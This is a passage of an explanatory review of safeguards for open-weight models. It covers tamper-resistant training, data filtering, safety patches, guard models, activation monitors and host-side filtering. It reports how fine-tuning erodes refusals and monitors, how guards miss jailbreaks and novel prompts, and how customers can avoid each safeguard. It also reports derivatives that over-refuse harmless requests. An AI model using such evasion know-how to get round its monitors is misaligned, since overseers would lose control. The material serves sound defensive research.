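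A defended model can also look safe because it has stopped working. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tuned eleven models on hazardous material for 500 steps. Every 100 steps, they measured safety (the share of WMDP biology questions the model got wrong) and capability (its average accuracy on three general tests). They multiplied the two and, in effect, averaged the product over the run. The TAR model came last, with a safety of 0.917 and a capability of only 0.144. Random guessing would get about 75 percent of four-option questions wrong, so a model that gets 92 percent wrong is probably failing to produce valid answers. Each test had only 100 questions, so the ranking of the other models is rough, but TAR's collapse is too large to be sampling error. Hossain and colleagues also found a very low general-knowledge score for TAR before any tampering.

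### Why the defences wear off

TAR is one of many such methods, and the others might have avoided its problems. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. Most are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others are meant to let it learn but destroy its general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

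Zloczower and colleagues found that methods for protecting safeguards from fine-tuning use just four kinds of training objective. Some keep the model safe under any change to its weights or internal states up to a certain size. Some remove the internal states that harmful answers rely on. Some, like TAR, simulate a short attack and train the model to withstand it. Others make the model lose ordinary ability as it learns harmful behavior. Each objective assumes a limited attacker. Training against changes up to a certain size doesn't cover larger ones, and simulating 64 steps of an attack doesn't cover the 65th. Since the developer can't add protection after release, an attacker can keep fine-tuning until the weights have left the protected region.

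To test this, the team applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They attacked each protected model at three training speeds, using the same harmful data for 3,375 steps. They did not tailor the attacks to the defences. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 1.

Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 and a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest training speed, the defences made practically no difference. The six protected models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model. One protected version of Llama 2 improved on ordinary tasks during the attack while its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393.

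A defence called VAA was a partial exception. It kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral, below 0.07 in every run, but it cut the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 66.4 to 42.5 percent before the attack began. With the same defence, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and its accuracy fell from 45.5 to 25.5 percent, which left the model of little use to attackers or anyone else.

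TAR was not among the six defences tested, and the team ran each combination only once, which is a real weakness given the experience of Qi and colleagues. Still, the explanation does not depend on any particular run. It predicts that a defence can delay an attack but not prevent it, and most of the 72 curves match that prediction.

Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best resistance found so far in independent tests is around several hundred fine-tuning steps. Methods that last longer usually damage the model's knowledge or fluency. Even thousands of steps, they add, may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

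### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning fails in part because the knowledge remains in the model. Developers can instead filter the pretraining data to try to keep the model from ever acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long this protection lasts by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

The team filtered out biology that might help someone build a weapon. Software searched every document for a long list of specialist terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then read the flagged documents and keep harmless ones, such as a news story that happened to mention pathogens. In the stricter version of the filter, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document. In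 the milder version, they used the classifier for the last stage of training, when the model sees the highest-quality data. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which was less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

The filtered models did poorly on the hazardous biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They also resisted learning the missing subject when the team fine-tuned them on it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Their resistance was more than ten times that of the unlearning methods the team tried on the unfiltered model.

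It is a large improvement by the field's standards, but it costs little to overcome. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A high-end chip sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would need just under nine hours. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives a similar figure for a single adversarial fine-tuning run, close to 10 hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, or about $50. An attacker who rents a few dozen chips can finish in minutes.

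Finding 300 million tokens of suitable text may be the harder part, though Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether that is a serious barrier. It probably stops a novice more reliably than a biologist who knows the literature, but such a biologist also has less need of the model.

Filtering has a second weakness, which can be exploited without retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models made good use of the relevant information when it was supplied in the prompt, as a search tool might do. They found that circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this, so the two defences complement each other. But none of the combinations they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

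It is unclear how well a search engine can make up for knowledge a model lacks. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test in large ones. If they are right, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would be a worse assistant than a knowledgeable one, even with a search engine.

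### Finer filters and active suppression

Later work has tried to make data filtering more precise. If a travel article contains two sentences about treating malaria, a document-level filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens. The training software either ignored the marked tokens when calculating updates or replaced them with a placeholder. Their models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to have any dangerous knowledge worth measuring, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

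Filtering tokens removed less of the model's biology knowledge than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Token filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Undoing token filtering also took ten times as much fine-tuning as undoing a leading unlearning method.

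In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, making the model slightly worse at predicting it. This technique tends to ruin general ability when applied to a finished model, but spreading it through pretraining hardly changed the model's loss on general text, although it did somewhat more harm in biology than filtering alone.

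They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. With filtering alone, a model of about 1 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens. Unlearning after pretraining raised that to 150,000, token filtering to 230,000, and suppression to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. In the smallest model, suppression required only three times as many tokens as filtering alone, so its advantage seems to grow with model size, at least over the range they tested.

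Two million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining data. It is also far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues reported, but the two numbers measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi used much smaller models, and predicting the next word of a medical article is probably easier than answering difficult questions about it. After the attack, their suppressed models did no worse on medical exam questions than the token-filtered ones, so the twentyfold figure may overstate the difference an attacker would notice.

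The models in the protein study have 35 million to 3 billion weights and learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Filtering viral proteins out of their training data made them worse at modelling viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins. The effect was again stronger in larger models. Here too, an attacker can fine-tune on the excluded data, and at about $50 a run, the cost is unlikely to deter a laboratory.

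### Which harms filtering can reduce

All of these successes concern bodies of knowledge. To help with a biological weapon, a model needs many facts that occur mainly in specialist texts, which a developer can find and remove from the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics, perhaps because the model can learn most of what it needs from the rest of the field.

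Filtering also does little to prevent harmful tendencies. A model needs no special knowledge to insult someone, and a few examples are enough to teach it the habit. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were less toxic by default, but harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. They worried that filtering out knowledge might similarly make refusal harder to teach, since a model might need to recognise a dangerous subject to refuse it. In their experiments, however, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did.

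Filtering is difficult for computer security because the knowledge needed to break into a network largely overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it, and both overlap with ordinary programming. A developer that removed all of it would have a poor coding assistant. Casper and colleagues list this case as an open question, along with whether filters work across languages and whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter ones. The disappointing outcome with gpt-oss suggests that results also depend on how well a developer filters the data.

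Filtering requires nothing from the furniture retailer, but it does not protect the refusals that the shop's own fine-tuning may have weakened.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, examines what happened to the safeguards in fine-tuned models that other people had published on Hugging Face, and whether a deployer can fix those models cheaply. Most research on this subject instead fine-tunes a model in the laboratory and measures the damage.

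The researchers first picked four popular text models of 1 to 2 billion weights, which had about 2,700 listed derivatives between them. A keyword search reduced these to about 1,300. A language model then checked whether each description stated the task, the training method, the data and anything about safety. The researchers read the descriptions of the best-documented models and chose a varied set. They kept two families for the main study, with eight derivatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. The sample includes models for coding and for security work, and some whose makers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Because the researchers favoured well-documented models, the sample can't show how safe the average derivative on Hugging Face is.

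Each model answered prompts from 15 public tests, which the researchers grouped into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better: safety, cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless requests, and general ability. The two model families had deteriorated in different ways.

The Llama derivatives lost an average of 4.9 points of safety and 9.5 points of general ability compared with Meta's instruction-tuned model. The safety average includes the base model from which Meta made the instruction-tuned version, which is not really a derivative and never had that training. Without it, the average safety loss is 3.1 points. Safety changes varied widely, from a loss of 14.2 points in one derivative to a gain of 6.2 in another.

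The Qwen derivatives had lost no safety on average, but they had become far more reluctant to answer harmless requests. Their score for answering such requests fell from 46.4 to 26.3 points. A test that counts only harmful answers would miss this problem, which could lead a shop's chatbot to refuse to discuss a knife block.

The repair is a patch that makes a small change to the model's weights. To create it, the researchers ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original, well-behaved model and compared the average internal states. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that roughly separates requests the model should refuse from those it should answer, and the patch strengthens that direction in the derivative. This requires no training. For models of this size, the calculation takes one to two minutes on a single older chip, and the same patch can be used on every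 derivative of the same original. The patch has the same form as a LoRA add-on but is extremely small. It would need 8,192 numbers for the 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights described earlier.

The table gives the average change in points after patching, using the version of the patch that the researchers applied at every size.

| Family | Derivatives | Safety | Cyber misuse | Answers harmless requests | General ability |
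|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

In the small Llama family, the patched derivatives were safer than Meta's own instruction-tuned model. The patch recovered about 55 percent of the losses from fine-tuning, averaged over all four scores, but three of the eight derivatives came out worse overall. In the small Qwen family it recovered 36 percent, but made the derivatives' main fault, their reluctance to answer, slightly worse. The side effects were larger in the bigger models, and in the 27-billion-parameter family they cancelled out the gains.

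Two older repair methods, tested on the small Llama derivatives, had different side effects. SafetyLock, which adjusts internal states while the model runs, raised safety by 5.8 points but reduced willingness to answer harmless requests by 13.8 points. RESTA, which adds a much larger correction to the weights, raised safety by 5.9 points and made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. Its overall improvement equalled that of the new patch, so a deployer that mostly receives harmless questions might reasonably prefer RESTA.

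The gains are also less certain than the precise scores imply. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was harmful, and they all agreed on only 22.4 percent of the answers. When Han and Takahashi used only one judge, the patch's measured effect on safety in the small models could change from a gain to a loss. The test prompts came from the same collections as the prompts used to make the patch, though no prompt appeared in both groups. The small Llama models were also weak to begin with. The instruction-tuned version scored only 16.9 for general ability, so any loss of ability would be hard to detect.

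### Why repair needs a willing fine-tuner

This kind of patch works only if someone chooses to load it. Han and Takahashi designed it for a deployer who has downloaded a derivative, suspects it has lost some of its safety, and wants to fix that before customers use it. The patch protects against those customers, who can't access the weights. Han and Takahashi tested fixed prompts and make no claim about users who adapt their prompts to the patched model.

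Someone who fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals has no reason to load the patch, and anyone with the files can remove it. Han and Takahashi also warn that the information in a patch could help people weaken refusals, and they plan a staged release with a review for misuse.

The furniture retailer is the kind of user they have in mind. If someone made a suitable patch for gpt-oss-20b, the retailer could load it, test the chatbot on dangerous requests and ordinary questions about furniture, and remove the patch if it did more harm than good. If the retailer then published the patched model, the garden centre would also receive the patch, until the garden centre's own fine-tuning gradually undid it.

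### Choosing between the three

| Approach | Durability | Loss of ordinary ability | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant training | Around several hundred steps in independent tests | 10.6 points of general knowledge in TAR's own tests, and far more in later ones | The original developer, before release |
| Filtering pretraining data | Up to 10,000 steps for hazardous biology, but none against information in the prompt | None observed in unrelated subjects, some in neighbouring ones | The original developer, before pretraining |
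| Repair after fine-tuning | Until someone removes it or retrains the model | More refusals of harmless requests, especially in larger models | Every fine-tuner or deployer who wants it |

On present evidence, filtering pretraining data is the best safeguard for a developer worried about weapons, because it lasts longest and reduces the model's ordinary abilities least. Its main drawback is timing. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter after pretraining may have to start again, and nobody can add filtering to models people have already downloaded.

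A developer can apply tamper-resistant training to a model it already has, and in principle the training could protect refusals as well as knowledge. So far, though, it reduces the model's abilities too much and delays determined attackers too little to be a good defense against them. It may still help keep safeguards intact through the harmless fine-tuning that most people do, and researchers could test that directly.

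Repairing safeguards doesn't prevent misuse by the person who holds the weights. But many derivatives come from people with no bad intentions, who can't filter the training data of a model that someone else has already trained. Applying a patch and then testing for both harmful answers and needless refusals is one of the few ways they can improve the weights themselves without a full round of safety training.

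## Can a developer's filters and monitors protect someone else's model?

The furniture retailer can make its fine-tuned chatbot safer without changing the weights again, by checking what customers type and what the chatbot answers. These checks don't depend on what fine-tuning did to the chatbot's refusals. If the chatbot agrees to explain how to build a bomb, a filter on the retailer's server can still stop the answer before a customer sees it.

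A developer can offer its filters to other companies in three forms. It can publish a guard model, which the retailer downloads and runs. It can run a moderation service, which scores messages the retailer's software sends it over the internet. If it hosts the retailer's model on its own servers, it can also filter the traffic there. With a downloaded guard, customers' messages stay with the retailer, but the retailer has to supply the hardware and install new versions. A moderation service needs no extra hardware, and its operator can improve it without any work by the retailer, but the operator sees the messages and decides which kinds of harm to look for.

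### How gpt-oss-safeguard labels a message

In October 2025 OpenAI released two guard models that anyone may download, use and modify. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as fine-tuned versions of the two gpt-oss models.

Older safety classifiers learn a policy indirectly, from thousands of examples that people have labeled as safe or unsafe. The training data doesn't include the rules those people followed. These classifiers run quickly and with little compute, but a developer that changes its rules has to train the classifier again. gpt-oss-safeguard instead receives the policy as text, together with the item it has to label.

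Suppose the retailer writes a policy that lets the chatbot discuss kitchen knives and paint stripper but forbids it to help anyone hurt people or to reveal another customer's address. For each message, the retailer's software sends the guard the policy along with either that message or the whole conversation. The guard writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies and then gives a label. The software can then block the message, pass it to an employee or just log it, since OpenAI leaves that choice to the deployer. If the guard flags a question about sharpening a bread knife, staff can read the reasoning, find the sentence in the policy that caused the mistake and rewrite it, and the new policy applies from the next message.

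The reasoning helps staff find mistakes, but it isn't a reliable record. OpenAI warns that it can include invented material, such as language that doesn't reflect the policy.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3 percent for the larger model and 43.6 percent for the smaller one. These figures understate how well the models judge individual policies, because OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all five right about 47 percent of the time. The original gpt-oss models scored about 32 percent on the same test, and gpt-5-thinking, a general OpenAI model, scored 43.2 percent. Safety Reasoner, the internal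 tool whose approach the two safeguard models copy, scored highest, at 52.2 percent.

OpenAI also tested the guards on two public datasets using F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. It reaches 100 percent only if both do. Both guards scored 82.9 percent on a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the larger guard scored 79.3 percent and the smaller one 79.9 percent, slightly below gpt-5-thinking. Judging by these tests, the retailer would gain little from the larger version.

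OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform the guard, so a company facing a complex risk may prefer to train one. The guard is also slow and expensive because it writes out its reasoning for every item, although a deployer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The larger version needs a high-end chip to itself. OpenAI recommends this kind of guard for new or changing harms, subtle cases, risks with few labelled examples, and uses where a good explanation matters more than speed.

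On its own products, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers over everything and sends only what they flag to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs while the user is already getting an answer, and OpenAI steps in if it finds a problem. Even so, safety reasoning took up as much as 16 percent of all computation in some launches before October 2025. Few furniture shops would accept that much overhead for a chatbot.

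A guard also has to read text from people who may want to fool it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models say a phrase that their instructions forbade. The larger guard resisted 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the gpt-oss model it came from, and the smaller guard resisted 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for its gpt-oss model. OpenAI considers this less important for a guard, because users don't chat with it directly, and the test used the guards as chatbots instead of as classifiers. But a guard still labels messages from users, so the retailer has a reason to test for this weakness.

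### Guard models from other companies

Several large companies publish guards. Meta's Llama Guard dates from 2023, and its fourth version can check images as well as text. Google's ShieldGemma checks for sexually explicit material, dangerous content, hate and harassment. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers up to 119 languages and dialects and has a middle label, "controversial", which the deployer can treat as safe or unsafe. Nvidia's Nemotron guard lets the deployer define categories, but Meta's and Google's do not, according to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026).

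Two studies allow a rough comparison of guards. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, tested many guards on 11 public safety tests with about 45,000 items. ServiceNow makes a rival guard, and it had to write its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes without one. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, many of them jailbreaks. Most of the prompts came from published collections, but 145 were new. In the table, the shares of harmful and harmless items come from ServiceNow's study, and the accuracy figures come from Young's.

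| Guard model | Maker | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Meta | 68% | 5% | 51.1% | 24.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | Google | 52% | 7% | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Nvidia | Not tested | Not tested | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | IBM | 90% | 15% | 84.8% | 46.9% |
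| Qwen3Guard, 8B | Alibaba | 87–94% | 9–18% | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | OpenAI | 86% | 14% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every filter involves a tradeoff, and in ServiceNow's figures the guards that catch more harmful items also tend to flag more harmless ones. Qwen3Guard catches 94 percent of harmful items if the deployer treats controversial items as unsafe, but it then flags 18 percent of harmless items instead of 9.

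In Young's test, Qwen3Guard was the most accurate guard on public prompts, at 91.0 percent, but its accuracy fell to 33.8 percent on new ones, the largest drop of any guard tested. Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts, though the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder, since many presented a harmful request as business or research.

But the new prompts exaggerate some of the drops. All but 10 of the 145 were meant to be harmful, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless conversations. A guard that lets nearly everything through scores well on harmless conversations, so its score falls on a set with few of them. Llama Guard 3 (the 8-billion-weight version) caught only 21.8 percent of harmful prompts over the whole test, so its 24.8 percent on the new ones probably isn't a decline. Qwen3Guard caught 82 percent of harmful prompts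 overall, so its decline is real.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One published example of a new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information). A guard arguably should allow this question. With only 145 prompts, each score also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

Young suggests that guards scoring similarly on public and new prompts might work better in practice. The 1-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3 had the best score on the new prompts, 51.0 percent. But it also wrongly flagged about 36 percent of harmless prompts, which would make it useless in a shop. A safer conclusion is that deployers should test any guard on their own messages, including unpublished ones.

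Two of the ten guards sometimes answered the harmful request instead of labelling it. Nvidia's guard did this in 13.6 percent of its responses, and an older Granite Guardian did it in 11.1 percent. A deployer can contain this failure by never showing the guard's output to users and by treating anything other than a valid label as an alarm.

Newer guards show that a filter doesn't have to be large. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tested its own models against other guards, and its smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, had the second-highest average score for classifying prompts, ahead of guards several times its size from Alibaba and Nvidia.

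Guards are much less reliable when a model acts instead of chatting. If the retailer lets its chatbot issue refunds, the chatbot may cause harm through a series of steps that each look ordinary. On ServiceNow's own test of such sequences, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 46 percent of the unsafe ones and Llama Guard 4 caught 21 percent. ServiceNow's guard caught 77 percent, but ServiceNow had trained it on similar material. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that operate a computer, every guard did fairly well on routine actions. On the hardest set, in which the researchers had added risks to the task, the best score was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

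A guard can also become outdated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Over the next three months, Sangfor monitored live traffic and found threats that the guard missed, some in unfamiliar wording and others on subjects it had not learned to recognise. The researchers picked six of these threats and trained a new version of the guard for each, which was possible because Sangfor was monitoring the traffic. If a retailer downloads a guard and never updates it, the guard will still have the gaps it had when it was downloaded.

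### Why a good filter still raises mostly false alarms

A filter with a low error rate in testing can still overwhelm a deployer with false alarms if nearly all its users are harmless. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 90 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

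True alarms: 0.90 × 100 = 90

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Of the 10,089 alarms, only 90, or fewer than 1 percent, are for harmful requests. If an employee spent one minute on each alarm, reviewing them all would take about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks. If the software blocked every flagged request automatically, it would also block 9,999 harmless requests.

The filter in this example is better than most published guards. At the rates the ServiceNow study reports for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the same traffic would produce 86 true alarms and about 140,000 false ones. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, because some harmless items in safety tests are written to look harmful, and few questions about sofas look harmful. The retailer can find the actual number only by running the guard on its own traffic.

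OpenAI's practice of using two filters in a row reduces false alarms. Suppose a slower, more thorough model with the same error rates reads only the 10,089 flagged requests. It would flag 81 of the 90 harmful ones and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. The slower model would also read only 1 percent of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. In practice, the second filter is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless message if the first one did, so the improvement would be smaller.

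The deployer also chooses how to respond to alarms, and a false alarm does much more damage if the deployer closes someone's account than if it only logs the alarm.

### Filters that stay on the developer's servers

OpenAI also runs a moderation service. Its developer documentation says the service is free and accepts text and images, even if they have nothing to do with an OpenAI model. The retailer could therefore send it every answer from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, though OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* says the service has usage limits. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, it applies categories that OpenAI has chosen in advance, so it can't check answers against the shop's own rules, such as a rule against revealing another customer's address.

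OpenAI restricts access more tightly to one classifier, released on 16 November 2026, which detects possible child sexual abuse material in images, including AI-generated ones. Possessing such material is a crime in most countries, so an ordinary developer can't collect examples to train a filter. OpenAI trained its classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of online child abuse.

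Online services already use hash matching, which relies on digital fingerprints, to recognise images that investigators have seen before. It can't find new images, so services need a classifier for those. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that OpenAI's classifier is free, but organisations have to apply for it and need a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC to get approval. ROOST, a non-profit that builds open safety tools, offers free software called Coop that does both. ROOST worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it isn't a neutral source.

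A company that runs an open-weight image generator for customers could apply to use the classifier to check the generator's output. The classifier doesn't depend on who made or retrained the generator. It doesn't check images that someone makes at home with a downloaded copy, unless that person uploads them to a service that uses the classifier.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse. At fal, which tested the classifier early, reviewers confirmed that 72 percent of its high-confidence alarms were previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, another early tester, one in four flagged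 cases led to a ban. These shares depend on how common abuse images are on each service, which is also why the filter in the example above raises mostly false alarms.

OpenAI published test results with the classifier, which ROOST calls the first such disclosure for a tool of this kind. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3 percent of abuse images labeled "Black", compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier is more likely to miss the abuse of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom works at ROOST, still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because other makers publish none and their tools may be no better. ROOST adds that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest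 children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

### Why an activation monitor fits only one version of a model

Every chatbot takes in and produces text, so a text filter works with any of them. The retailer could replace gpt-oss-20b with a Qwen model and keep the same filter. An activation monitor reads a model's internal states, which have no common format across models.

While a model processes a message, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A simple monitor multiplies each number by a weight it has learned, adds up the results (written w · h), adds a constant b and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

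score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A developer finds w and b by training on messages that people have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless. The monitor takes almost no compute to run and can flag a message before the model starts to reply. But the learned weights work only if each position in h keeps the meaning it had during training. A different model may not have the same number of positions. A fine-tuned version of the same model has the same number, but fine-tuning may have changed what they represent.

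*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how well monitors trained on a model work after the model is changed. Duan trained four kinds of monitor on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. One looked for harmful requests, one for high-stakes situations and one for personal information, while the fourth separated unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous. Duan then froze the monitors and tested them on the same held-out prompts before and after changing the models in up to twelve ways. The study placed monitors at six depths in each model and used five training runs for each monitor.

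The measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large and considered a monitor unusable if its AUC fell below 0.70.

| Change to the model | Tests | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression, by storing numbers less precisely | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
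| LoRA add-on | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA add-on merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA training on a compressed model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Compression hardly affected the monitors, probably because, unlike fine-tuning, it is meant to keep the model's behaviour the same. The monitor for personal information degraded most, with a large drop in 57 percent of tests, compared with 8 percent for the monitor that separated unsafe requests from safe ones. The study's three kinds of training included one on refusals and one on removing personal information. The refusal-related monitor stayed fairly stable after the refusal training, so changing a model's behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for that behaviour.

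AUC understates the practical damage. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless requests, as in the earlier example, the detection rate of the typical monitor for harmful requests fell by 10 percentage points after an update. The monitor still produces scores, so the deployer will not know they are less accurate without running a new test.

New monitors that Duan trained on the updated models typically regained 98 percent of the lost performance, so the models still contained the information the monitors needed, in a slightly different form. Another method takes less work and needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model, records their internal states h and h′, and finds a table of numbers A for which A · h′ is as close as possible to h. The old monitor then reads A · h′ instead of h′.

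Duan tried this in 216 cases, of which 111 needed a repair, and it worked in all of them. His standard was lenient, since a monitor only had to regain half of its loss or reach an AUC above 0.70, but the results were usually much better. The monitors for personal information returned to about 0.86, the same as before the update.

The repair requires a copy of the original model, which the furniture retailer has. The garden centre that downloaded the retailer's derivative would first have to find out which model it came from. Duan also ran the 2,520 tests on variations of only two fairly small models. None of the fine-tuning in the study was designed to deceive a monitor, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to.

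### What a host can enforce, and on whom

Some companies fine-tune models for customers, host the fine-tuned models, or do both. Because this happens on their own servers, they can intervene at stages where the developer of a downloaded model can't.

A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can screen the training data. In August 2025, a customer asked on OpenAI's community forum why the company had rejected a training file that had passed its public moderation service, which suggests that its fine-tuning service screens more strictly. Screening has limited value, though, because examples that pass moderation tools can still weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023.

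The company can therefore also test the model by sending it the same harmful requests before and after training, and decline to run it if it has become much worse. Because the company controls the training, it can add the penalty on changes to an answer's opening words. It also has both versions of the model, so it can repair an activation monitor after each fine-tuning job. None of these measures finds bad behaviour that appears only on prompts the company didn't think to try.

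Filtering the traffic doesn't depend on finding such behaviour in advance, because a filter between the model and its users works the same way whatever the customer has done to the weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, says that fine-tuning can remove the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. The technology for 15 of the 20 measures is already in commercial use, but Ansari judges those measures ready only where the deployer cooperates and the users have limited or moderate skill. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven of them.

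Whether a customer can turn a safeguard off depends mainly on whose computer runs it.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded guard model or activation monitor | The customer | Delete it |
| Moderation service | Its operator, when the customer's software calls it | Stop calling it |
| Screening of training data | The fine-tuning service | Train the model elsewhere |
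| Tests of the finished model | The fine-tuning service or host | Run the model elsewhere |
| Filter on live traffic | The host | Use a setting, if the host offers one, or run the model elsewhere |

Customers can run an open-weight model wherever they choose, but not a closed one. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service never receives the weights, so the developer's filters still apply to every request. With an open-weight model, the customer can use a company that only rents out chips and normally doesn't see the messages.

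These safeguards therefore protect a willing deployer, its customers, and anyone its customers might try to harm through its product, but they don't protect the public from someone who downloads a model to misuse it.

Even well-intentioned deployers may not install any of the developer's filters or monitors. The Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b lists 5,595 downloads in a month, while gpt-oss-120b had more than three million a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different times and many deployers may use a smaller guard model or a moderation service instead.

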